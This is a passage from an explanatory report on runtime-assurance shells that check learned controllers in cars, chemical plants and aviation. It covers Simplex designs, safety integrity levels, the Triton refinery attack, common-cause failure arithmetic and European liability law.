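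The formula is simple, but its constants are hard to choose. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and c = 8 m/s². If the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 79 metres; at 6 m/s², it needs 39 metres. The two-second rule gives 60 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would pull into a 79-metre gap, and each of them would make the shell brake again. The 39-metre gap requires hard braking that may be impossible on a wet road.

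The rule needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so a checker simpler than the planner can apply it independently. The planner, often a neural network, proposes a path. As in a Simplex shell, the checker calculates whether the path keeps the required distances and, if not, replaces it with a braking manoeuvre.

### When the checker shares the planner's perception

The checker needs the positions of the other vehicles, and it often gets them from the same perception software as the planner. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s is 50 metres from a stationary lorry, and the software misses the lorry and reports the next vehicle, 150 metres ahead. The checker correctly calculates that the gap to that vehicle is long enough and approves the path, so the car hits the lorry.

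A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why a separate perception system matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as a pedestrian. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could have been an independent check, was inactive because Uber's software was driving.

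Some robot shells deliberately share the planner's perception. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the attention values inside a vision-language-action model, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of an image. This saves computation because the model already calculates these values. But if the model completely overlooks an obstacle, the filter may miss it too.

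Bansal and colleagues removed part of this dependence in Perception Simplex, which they published in 2024. Its safety layer ignores the driving network's list of obstacles and searches the data from the lidar, a laser scanner, with a simple geometric algorithm. They proved that the algorithm detects every obstacle whose height y satisfies

y ≥ k·x + b

where x is the distance to the obstacle, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This also gives a highest safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 16 m/s.

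Perception Simplex checks only whether an obstacle exists, and its only response is to stop. It has no information about lanes, so it also stops for a parked car beside the road.

### Synergistic Simplex

Synergistic Simplex, which the same group presented in May 2026, was designed to cure this excess of caution. Its full design has two links between the driving network and the safety layer:

1. The driving network proposes a command and reports where the lanes are.
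2. The safety layer finds obstacles in the lidar data and uses the reported lanes to sort them. For an obstacle in the car's own lane it brakes, for one in a neighbouring lane it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores the rest.
3. If the proposed command breaks a safety rule, the safety layer sends back the violated limits and, as described earlier, allows one new attempt before it brakes.

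The second step breaks a long-standing principle in safety standards that a verified layer must not rely on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues therefore restrict which learned functions the safety layer may use. They draw the car's software as a graph in which arrows show which function feeds which, and they allow a learned function only if no path of arrows connects it to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection passes this test, but an image-processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector fails it, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer that is supposed to catch the detector's mistakes.

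The paper argues that the lane reports add no new danger when obstacle detection alone fails, because the lanes are then correct. If lane detection fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does. The two designs differ when both functions fail. Suppose a lane fault has a 50 per cent chance of causing an unsafe action and a 50 per cent chance of misleading the safety layer, and an unnoticed obstacle fault has an 80 per cent chance of causing an unsafe action. By the paper's formulas, the risk of an unsafe action when both fail is 90 per cent without a shell, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 70 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

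The condition treats two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even if a third function feeds both. In the tests, one end-to-end network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a blinded camera or a fault in shared layers could disable both functions at once. Double failures may therefore be much more common than they would be if the functions failed independently.

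Tests of the lane link used the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each setting. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

| Shell | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
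|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both shells prevented every collision. With either shell, the car never completed a route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, the lane reports raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. The successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a shell.

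The CARLA network cannot accept new limits, so the researchers tested the other link in a second simulator, nuPlan. The planner there often received the warning early enough to change lanes, and the car completed 29 of the 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. No test has yet combined the two links in one car.

The safety proof assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still. It also holds for obstacles that move away, so it covers a motorway with separate carriageways, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. The driving network and the safety layer both used data from the lidar, so a lidar failure could make both fail.

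### Commands that are safe but ruin the journey

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still fail its mission, for example by passing the last exit before it runs out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) extends the shell's rules to cover the whole journey. A mission consists of required checkpoints, a destination, forbidden areas and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the shell simulates it several steps ahead and checks at each step whether the car keeps safe distances and stays on the road, and whether it can still complete the mission. If either check fails, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

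The shell was tested in a simple motorway simulator by corrupting the planner's commands so that the car skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted its budget. Each method was tested in 108 runs.

| Shell | Missions completed | Runs with a forbidden-area violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Check of the mission's present state | 44% | 29% |
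| Simulation of future mission states | 73% | 15% |

The Simplex shell made no difference because the faulty commands were usually safe to drive. Checking the present state detected faults in 41 per cent of runs, but too late to save the mission because, as with the car near the wall, a state can obey every rule even when no remaining command leads to success. Simulating one step ahead completed 52 per cent of missions and simulating four steps completed 72 per cent, but simulating eight steps added almost nothing more. With a pretrained neural network as the planner, the shell raised success from 28 to 75 per cent in 36 runs.

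Looking ahead also caused some unnecessary rejections. In runs without faults, the shell rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. These percentages are rough, because the success rates reported for that test appear to come from only six runs per setting.

The fallback is the larger weakness. In all 30 failed missions the shell had already switched to it, and in 24 of them the car broke a driving-safety limit. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the shell usually detects the problem but cannot always recover, especially in dense traffic. The fallback slows the car down in its lane, and nobody had calculated beforehand from which states that would work. A Simplex designer would start with that calculation, and a mission-level shell would also need a fallback that can plan a new route.

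## Shells in industrial control

Unlike a car in dense traffic, a chemical plant or refinery usually has a simple fallback, which is to shut down. These plants have long used a safety instrumented system as their shell. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it stops the process when a measurement crosses a limit.

The rules for these systems come from IEC 61511, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 first edition. Under the standard, engineers should make the process itself as safe as they can and add protective systems for the remaining risk.

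### A high-pressure trip

Suppose a reactor vessel normally runs at 10 bar and can withstand 16. The plant's ordinary controller holds the pressure steady by adjusting a feed valve. If that valve sticks open, the pressure rises by up to 0.2 bar per second. The safety instrumented system then acts in four steps:

1. A separate sensor measures the pressure.
2. A separate logic unit compares the reading with the trip point, 14 bar.
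3. Above 14 bar, the unit cuts the power to a second valve on the feed line, and a spring closes it.
4. The valve stays closed until an operator resets the system.

The trip point depends on how fast the system responds. If the sensor and logic unit need 1 second and the valve needs 5, the pressure can rise by another 1.2 bar before the flow stops. The trip point must then be no higher than 14.8 bar to keep the pressure within the 16 bar limit, and setting it at 14 bar leaves 0.8 bar for sensor error. If the valve took 12 seconds to close, the pressure could reach 16.6 bar even if the logic worked correctly.

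The trip is one of several layers of protection. An alarm at 12 bar would give an operator 10 seconds to act before the trip. If the trip failed, a mechanical relief valve set to 15.5 bar could still protect the vessel.

IEC 61511 requires the safety instrumented system to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system. If both used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at 9 bar, the controller would keep opening the feed valve to reach its 10 bar setpoint, and the safety system would not trip. One fault would cause the danger and disable the protection. The standard allows such sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Separate devices can also fail together, as in the standard's example of a process material that plugs both the sensors and the relief valves.

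### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades each safety function by its average probability of failing when the plant needs it. The last column shows how often the vessel's pressure would rise dangerously and the trip would fail to stop it, if ordinary control failed once every 11 years. That is the lowest failure rate engineers may assume for a control system not built to the standard.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Years between failures of both control and trip |
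|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 110 to 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 110,000 to 1.1 million |

Testing affects the level as much as hardware does. A shut-off valve that is always open can stick unnoticed. If it sticks on average once in 100 years and engineers test it every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average, which gives a probability of failure of 0.005. This is within level 2, although the sensor and logic unit add to the total. Testing the valve every three years would raise its probability of failure to 0.015, which is level 1.

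Level 4 functions are rare, and under the standard, engineers should avoid them where they can by redesigning the process or adding other layers. According to the standard, engineers can judge many systematic causes of failure, such as design errors, only qualitatively. The probabilities mostly describe parts that wear out or break at random.

### What a shutdown costs

A trip stops production, and restarting can be more dangerous than normal operation. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. Several units tripping at once may also overload a shared flare, which burns off the gas they release. IEC 61511 therefore calls for designers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, and to set a maximum rate of unnecessary trips.

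Unnecessary trips also tempt operators to bypass the system. Some bypasses are legitimate, such as those used to test a sensor without stopping the plant, and the standard calls for an alarm during a bypass and a rule for ending it. If the vessel's trip is off for even one week a year, its probability of failure rises from 0.005 to about 0.024, which moves it from level 2 to level 1. The real effect could be worse if the bypass coincides with a restart.

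During a bypass, a person can watch the gauge and stop the plant by hand, but only if the process is slow enough. Munteanu (2021) notes in *Formal Approaches to Control System Security* that a chemical reactor may rupture within minutes, while heating a tank of water can take hours.

### Enforcers beside the controllers

A safety instrumented system can usually only stop the process. An enforcer can instead correct individual commands and keep the plant running. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) presents an enforcer designed for programmable logic controllers, the small, rugged computers that run most plants. These controllers repeat a scan cycle of reading the sensors, calculating, and sending commands to pumps and valves.

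The enforcer is a separate device between the controller and the rest of the plant. It works even if malicious code has taken over the controller:

1. The enforcer passes the sensor readings to the controller.
2. It lets the controller's commands through as long as they fit a formal rule.
3. If a command does not fit, the enforcer blocks it, along with any further wrong commands in that cycle.
4. When the controller finishes, the enforcer sends a permitted sequence of commands in its place, and both start the next cycle together.

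Like the edit automata described earlier, the enforcer can suppress and insert actions. Lanotte and colleagues prove that it is sound and transparent, and that both properties still hold in a network of controllers.

The enforcer must also be secured, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that it has a much smaller job than the controller. It has no internet or USB connection, and its rule depends on the physics of the plant, so engineers can upgrade the controller without changing the enforcer. This argument is convincing for a plant that stays the same, but if engineers install a larger pump, they also have to revise the rule, and the design forbids doing so while the enforcer is running.

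The test plant was a simplified simulation of a water treatment testbed, with three tanks. Each tank had a real controller running on a small computer and an enforcer on an FPGA chip. The researchers put malicious code into the controllers in five ways.

| Controller attacked | What the malicious code did | Intended damage | Result with enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | Dropped commands to close the valve to tank 2 | Tank 2 overflows | Overflow at first, none after a rule change |
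| Tank 2 | Made the water level look lower than it was | Tank 2 overflows | No overflow |
| Tank 1 | Opened and closed the valve rapidly | Valve wears out | Rapid switching stopped |
| Tank 2 | Sent rapidly alternating requests to open and close the valve | Valve wears out | Rapid switching stopped by tank 1's enforcer |
| Tank 3 | Started a pump when the tank was empty | Pump breaks | Pump stayed off |

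In the first attack, the tank overflowed even though the enforcer applied its rules correctly. The original rule for tank 1's controller covered only the pumps that fill tank 1, so the controller could ignore a request to close the valve without breaking any rule. The researchers then added a rule that the valve must close in the same cycle as the request. They could see that this rule was missing because they had written the attack themselves. The Dresden thesis had the same advantage of hindsight with its seven disasters.

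The third attack kept the water in tank 2 within its normal range, so a trip on high water level would not have activated. The enforcer stopped the attack with a rule that the valve may not both open and close within 10 seconds. This rule can conflict with the one added after the first attack. If a compromised controller requests opening and then closing within 10 seconds, one rule requires the valve to close and the other forbids it. The researchers used the two rules in separate experiments, and the operators of a plant that needed both would have to decide which takes priority.

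The enforcers used 5 per cent of the chip's resources for rules that covered 1,000 scan cycles and 13 per cent for rules that covered 10,000. Lanotte and colleagues call the delay negligible and put the network delay at 100 microseconds, which is 1 per cent of a 10-millisecond scan cycle but 10 per cent of a 1-millisecond one.

The guarantees assume that the sensor readings are genuine. The enforcer receives the readings before the controller does, so malicious code inside the controller cannot feed it false ones. The guarantees do not cover an attacker who tampers with the sensor itself, which can give the enforcer false readings.

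### The attack on a safety system in Saudi Arabia

On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of a refinery complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast offline. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Investigators later found malware, now known as Triton, in the safety instrumented system. It is the first publicly known malware to target such a system.

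The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment against a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others meant to disable a refinery's safety system while it appeared to work normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, their software caused a fault, and the safety system responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Prosecutors also allege that the group later tried and failed to break into a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

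Nobody was hurt, but the company lost production and money. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the specialists who supported the safety system did not at first recognise an attack. The company called in security experts only after repeated failures. A trip with no visible cause in the process is therefore a reason to suspect an attack as well as a faulty part.

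The safety system detected a fault in itself and moved the plant to a safe state, as one of the design goals described earlier requires. This was fortunate, and Jeffries and colleagues expect the attackers to be working on a version that succeeds. A shell that switched itself off after an internal fault, as Auto GCAS does, would have left the refinery unprotected.

The attack also exposed a gap in how engineers think about independence. An attacker would disable the trip before raising the pressure, so the trip would almost certainly fail whatever its integrity level. Only a layer that the attacker cannot reach, such as the mechanical relief valve, would still protect the vessel. A shell therefore needs separate access as well as separate parts. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the company had not properly separated the refinery's safety network from its other networks.

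In late 2017 the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, disclosed the weakness and advised its customers on protecting their systems. Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating safety networks from control and business networks, locking safety controllers against program changes during normal operation, and raising an alarm whenever somebody unlocks one. They also recommend mechanical protection and safety logic built from simple electrical relays, which are harder to attack remotely. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the second edition of IEC 61511, published in February 2016, had already added a requirement to assess security risks 18 months before the shutdown.

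### When AI chooses the settings

A learned optimiser might only choose set-points, the values that the ordinary controllers try to hold, without controlling any valve directly. This can weaken the trip's protection even though the trip remains in place.

Suppose the reactor gives a better yield at higher pressure, and an optimiser raises the set-point from 10 to 13 bar. If the pressure normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, the trip point was 8 standard deviations away and is now 2. The plant might then need the trip every month instead of once in 11 years. If the shut-off valve stuck, an emergency would occur within about a month, long before the yearly test found the fault. The trip would therefore fail roughly once in 100 years, about as often as the valve sticks, compared with about once in 2,300 years before the change.

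Adapting the process can also make the trip point wrong. If the pressure can rise by 0.4 bar per second under a new recipe, it would reach 16.4 bar after a trip at 14 bar, which is above the vessel's limit. Engineers therefore have to limit the feed mixture and everything else the trip calculation depends on, not only the set-point. A fixed ceiling of 11 bar and a list of approved recipes would do this, if the optimiser could not change either.

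Government advice takes a similar line. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from seven countries in all, covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It also advises plant operators to:

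- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out of the plant network to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the network.

The last point follows the same reasoning as the lesson from Triton, since an AI system with a permanent connection would give attackers another way in.

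Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than readers may infer from the guidance. At 0.2 bar per second, the pressure takes 20 seconds to rise from 10 bar to the trip point, which leaves operators little time to work out what an optimiser has done. CISA itself warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Operators therefore need to keep practising manual control for a return to it to be safe.

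The guidance suggests that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. If a learned detector replaced the 14-bar trip, engineers would lose a limit they can check with simple arithmetic, so it is safer to add the detector and keep the trip.

The guidance is voluntary, and its worked example, an AI system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, is fictional. Google's data centre cooling is probably the best-known real case of fixed limits around a learned controller. Google reported in 2018 that a neural network system chose new cooling settings every five minutes. A local control system checked each setting against limits set by the operators, who could return to conventional rules at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent, but not how often the local system rejected a setting. Cooling is also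 a less demanding test of safety, because an error would usually damage computers or interrupt a service, while a similar error in a reactor could kill people.

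## How much safety a shell can be credited with

The limits around Google's cooling software take the same approach as Simplex and safety filters. Engineers verify a small shell to a high standard so that they can use a controller they cannot verify to that standard.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a similar arrangement at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults, so regulators expected only that it would fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. The safety of such a pair depends on how often they fail together.

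### The arithmetic

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its shell misses 1 in 1,000 of these failures. If the two fail independently, there is one accident per 10 million hours. But suppose 1 per cent of the controller's failures also disable the shell, for example because both use the same sensor. Those failures alone cause one accident per million hours. In general,

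accident rate = F · (c + (1 - c) · m)

where F is the controller's failure rate, c is the share of its failures that also disable the shell, and m is the shell's miss rate for the rest.

| Share that disables the shell (c) | Miss rate for the rest (m) | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 910,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million |

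If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both the controller and the shell, making the shell a thousand times more reliable hardly reduces accidents. Removing nine-tenths of these shared causes makes accidents more than five times rarer.

A shared portion of one per cent may be optimistic. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, estimates it at 4.5 per cent for hardware and 42.9 per cent for software. The example would then have an accident every 218,000 hours with the hardware value, or every 23,000 hours with the software value. These estimates come from grading design features, not from counting failures, and they describe redundant copies of the same component. A shell that works differently from its controller should have a smaller shared portion, but its designers need evidence for that.

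Littlewood and Rushby reproduce a derivation of civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these may be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each failure can occur at most once per billion hours on average. The controller in the example, with 1 per cent shared causes, would cause about 11 accidents in the fleet's lifetime. To meet the limit, at most 1 in 100,000 of its failures could get past the shell for any reason.

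### Why independence is hard to claim

A controller and its safety shell can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose each fails in 1 in 1,000 situations, but only in the hardest 1 per cent, such as thick fog. Within that 1 per cent, each fails 1 time in 10. If their failures there are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 situations overall, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

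Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing the shell's miss rate with the probability that it has any relevant fault at all. A shell without faults also works in fog, so this probability does not depend on how hard a situation is. Their bound is

accident rate ≤ M + F · P

where M is the accident rate due to mechanisms that the controller and the shell share, and P is the probability that the shell is imperfect. They consider values of P between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software. If P is 1 in 1,000, the controller in the example has one accident per 10 million hours, plus whatever M adds.

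M therefore still sets the limit. British nuclear guidance advises assessors not to claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. Assessors also have to judge P rather than measure it, and a doubt about the requirements should lower their confidence in both the controller and the shell. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a follow-up by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this dependence and relaxes "perfect" to "quasi-perfect".

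### Common causes and the evidence against them

| Common cause | How it defeats both | Evidence that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensors | One false reading misleads the controller and the shell | A separate sensor of another type, and tests that freeze or disconnect each sensor in turn |
| Shared model | Both rely on brakes that are weaker than the model predicts | Measurements on the real machine in its worst permitted condition |
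| Shared power | One failed supply stops both | Separate supplies, or actuators that move to a safe position without power, and tests that cut each supply |
| Same design team | Both contain the same misunderstanding | Independent hazard analysis, and tests that count the hazards both miss |
| One intruder | An attacker reaches both through one network | Separate access, attempted break-ins by a hired team, and a protection that no computer controls |

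Engineers can find the first three by tracing connections on a diagram. The dependency graph that Bansal and colleagues draw for a car's software would work for this if it also included sensors and power supplies. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a dependent failure analysis of this kind that developers carried out for a drone that inspects mines.

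Developers can share a misunderstanding that no diagram shows, and hiring a second team only partly solves the problem. Littlewood and Rushby cite repeated experiments showing that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and check software, proposes a way to measure whether the builder and checker share blind spots. Testers estimate how often the checker misses flaws planted independently of the builder and compare that with how often it misses the builder's own flaws. If it misses 5 per cent of the planted flaws but 20 per cent of the builder's, the two share blind spots. The paper recommends separate results for each type of flaw, since a checker may be independent of the builder for one type but not another.

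Engineers can test a shell by replaying the controller's real failures and counting how many the shell misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, they need about 300 failures with no misses. If the controller fails once per 10,000 hours, collecting that many takes 3 million hours. Simulation is faster, but it leaves out any cause of failure common to the controller and the shell that nobody modelled.

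The attack on the Saudi refinery showed that failure-rate calculations do not account for intruders. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, points out that existing guarantees assume a monitor makes either no errors or random ones. Under attack, the accident rate depends on how often attacks succeed, which engineers cannot calculate from component failure data.

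### Verifying the shell

Engineers usually start by proving that the shell's logic keeps a mathematical model of the machine within the safety rules. A proof covers every case in the model, including those no tester would try. It does not show that the model matches the machine or that the program matches the logic.

The next step is to prove that the program implements the logic. Tools can generate a monitor directly from a formal rule, or check each generated program against its source. Checking each program is easier than proving the generator correct for all programs. The proof that a program implements the logic may still not cover the compiler, the processor, or delays caused by other software on the same computer.

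Fault injection tests the assembled system by deliberately introducing faults, so it covers only the faults that testers choose. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which engineers tested a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance and monitored others during operation. The monitors detected the injected faults. Tests on a physical rig showed that some requirements ran into hardware limits even though they had appeared satisfied in simulation.

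According to Littlewood and Rushby, random testing can support a claimed failure probability as low as about 1 in 10,000 per demand, if the tests resemble real use and the testers can tell right responses from wrong ones. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in that figure takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A single failure disproves any claim that the shell is perfect, and they would then replace the whole shell.

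An operating record covers the real machine in real conditions, but it accumulates slowly. The fleet of 100 aircraft would need about 10,000 years without an accident to demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space habitats, notes that aviation instead combines calculated probabilities with qualitative evidence about how engineers built the system. A record also goes out of date when the machine, its surroundings or its attackers change.

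### When the rule misses the hazard

A shell can pass all these checks and still enforce the wrong rule. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor reset part of the electronics, which blanked their main displays. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have revealed the error.

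A rule can also be too narrow. On 8 February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had stopped the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the condition that keeps the aircraft safe, here a sensible distribution of fuel, instead of each component's own requirements. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier.

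Engineers can misjudge the size of a hazard too. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow far exceeded the "maximum credible" accident in an earlier risk analysis. The collider's operators then revised the scenario and the protection. Verification cannot replace learning from such accidents, because it starts from a hazard that somebody has already described.

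### The risks a shell adds

In *Cyber–Physical Systems*, Furrer lists four risks of his protective shell:

- It adds hardware, software and processes, which bring new ways to fail and new targets for attackers.
- Its learned parts may make decisions that nobody can explain, which creates legal and audit problems even when the decisions are correct.
- Those parts may malfunction through poor training, faults or attacks.
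- People may use the AI unethically and harm others, even by accident.

The first and third can be added to the arithmetic. Suppose the shell in the example intervenes wrongly once in 1,000 hours and 1 in 100 of these interventions hurts somebody. The shell then causes one accident per 100,000 hours, about nine times as many as it fails to prevent. The machine is still about nine times safer than without a shell, but better detection of real dangers would barely reduce the accident rate, because the shell itself would be the main hazard, as with MCAS and Qantas Flight 72.

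The second risk is harder to quantify. An explanation helps investigators after an accident, but it does not make the decision safer at the time. Furrer says little about what unethical use would mean for a shell. An employer could, for example, use the shell's detailed records to discipline operators.

### Liability and European law

Cars illustrate the liability gap that Furrer describes. A driver who brakes too late is usually responsible. If a shell brakes without reason and causes a crash, the blame could fall on the maker of the shell, the controller or the faulty sensor, or on the company that chose the settings. A manufacturer may therefore prefer a shell that only warns, even where automatic braking would prevent more injuries.

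European law is closing part of this gap. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the accident records that Furrer recommends. Injured people can claim compensation under the directive, but a factory cannot claim for production lost to an unnecessary stop. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

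As of early December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies to new machines. It requires that a hardware or software fault in the control system not lead to a hazardous situation, but it has no specific rules for machine learning. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it on 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A learned detector may need this assessment, while a fixed pressure trip that does the same job does not. Manufacturers must prevent changes to settings, including changes made by learning, that could create a hazard. Software-based safety systems must be able to record their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the records last a year.

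The 2024 version of the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment. The AI system's maker must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. The 2024 text applied these duties to products from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Either way, these duties do not bind manufacturers in December 2026.

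### Foundation models as assistants

Writing rules, tests and proofs for a shell takes expert labour, which AI may reduce. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a research agenda for using foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. They would help build explicit descriptions of a machine's surroundings, generate tests, and produce proofs and monitors. A Simplex shell would then use the results during operation.

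The proposed method resembles the one Arya and colleagues used for robot plans, in which an independent tool checks a model's suggestions. For example, TARGET uses a foundation model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language. Conventional software then checks the translation and turns it into driving scenarios for a simulator. Engineers have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the model.

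Zheng and colleagues identify four open problems: turning informal intentions into precise rules, connecting a machine's internal description to the physical world, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping the evidence valid as the system changes. They want researchers to start with tasks that have a clear test of correctness, then verify whole systems, and leave unrestricted general-purpose models for last.

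The earlier example of the perception software missing a lorry illustrates why the second problem matters most for a shell's credibility. The agenda could also create a new common cause of failure, because one model could introduce the same misinterpretation into the rule, the tests and the monitor. Engineers could reduce this risk by having people derive the top-level rules from accident data without the model's help. The agenda reports no experiments of its own.

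### Do shells encourage weak controllers?

Relying on a shell for safety could tempt companies to deploy controllers they would otherwise consider too unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers, but insist that it does not replace confidence in the controller. Zheng and colleagues answer that a shell separates what a controller can do from what it is allowed to do. A powerful controller may propose any action, but it can act only while the conditions for safety hold.

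This reply is sound for an exact shell whose assumptions hold. But if the shell and the controller share any causes of failure, the accident rate rises in proportion to the controller's failure rate. If the controller in the example failed once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, accidents would happen every 91,000 hours instead of every 910,000.

The total number of accidents also depends on how many machines companies deploy. The shell makes each machine about 91 times safer, but if companies respond by deploying more than 91 times as many machines, there will be more accidents in total. Data on whether shells have this effect in practice are scarce.

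Regulators could limit the temptation by capping how often the shell may need to intervene. In the example, 100 machines that each run 3,000 hours a year should need about 30 justified interventions a year. If they needed 300, the controller would be relying on the shell ten times as often as assumed in its safety case, and the operator could withdraw the controller before the shell failed to intervene when needed.
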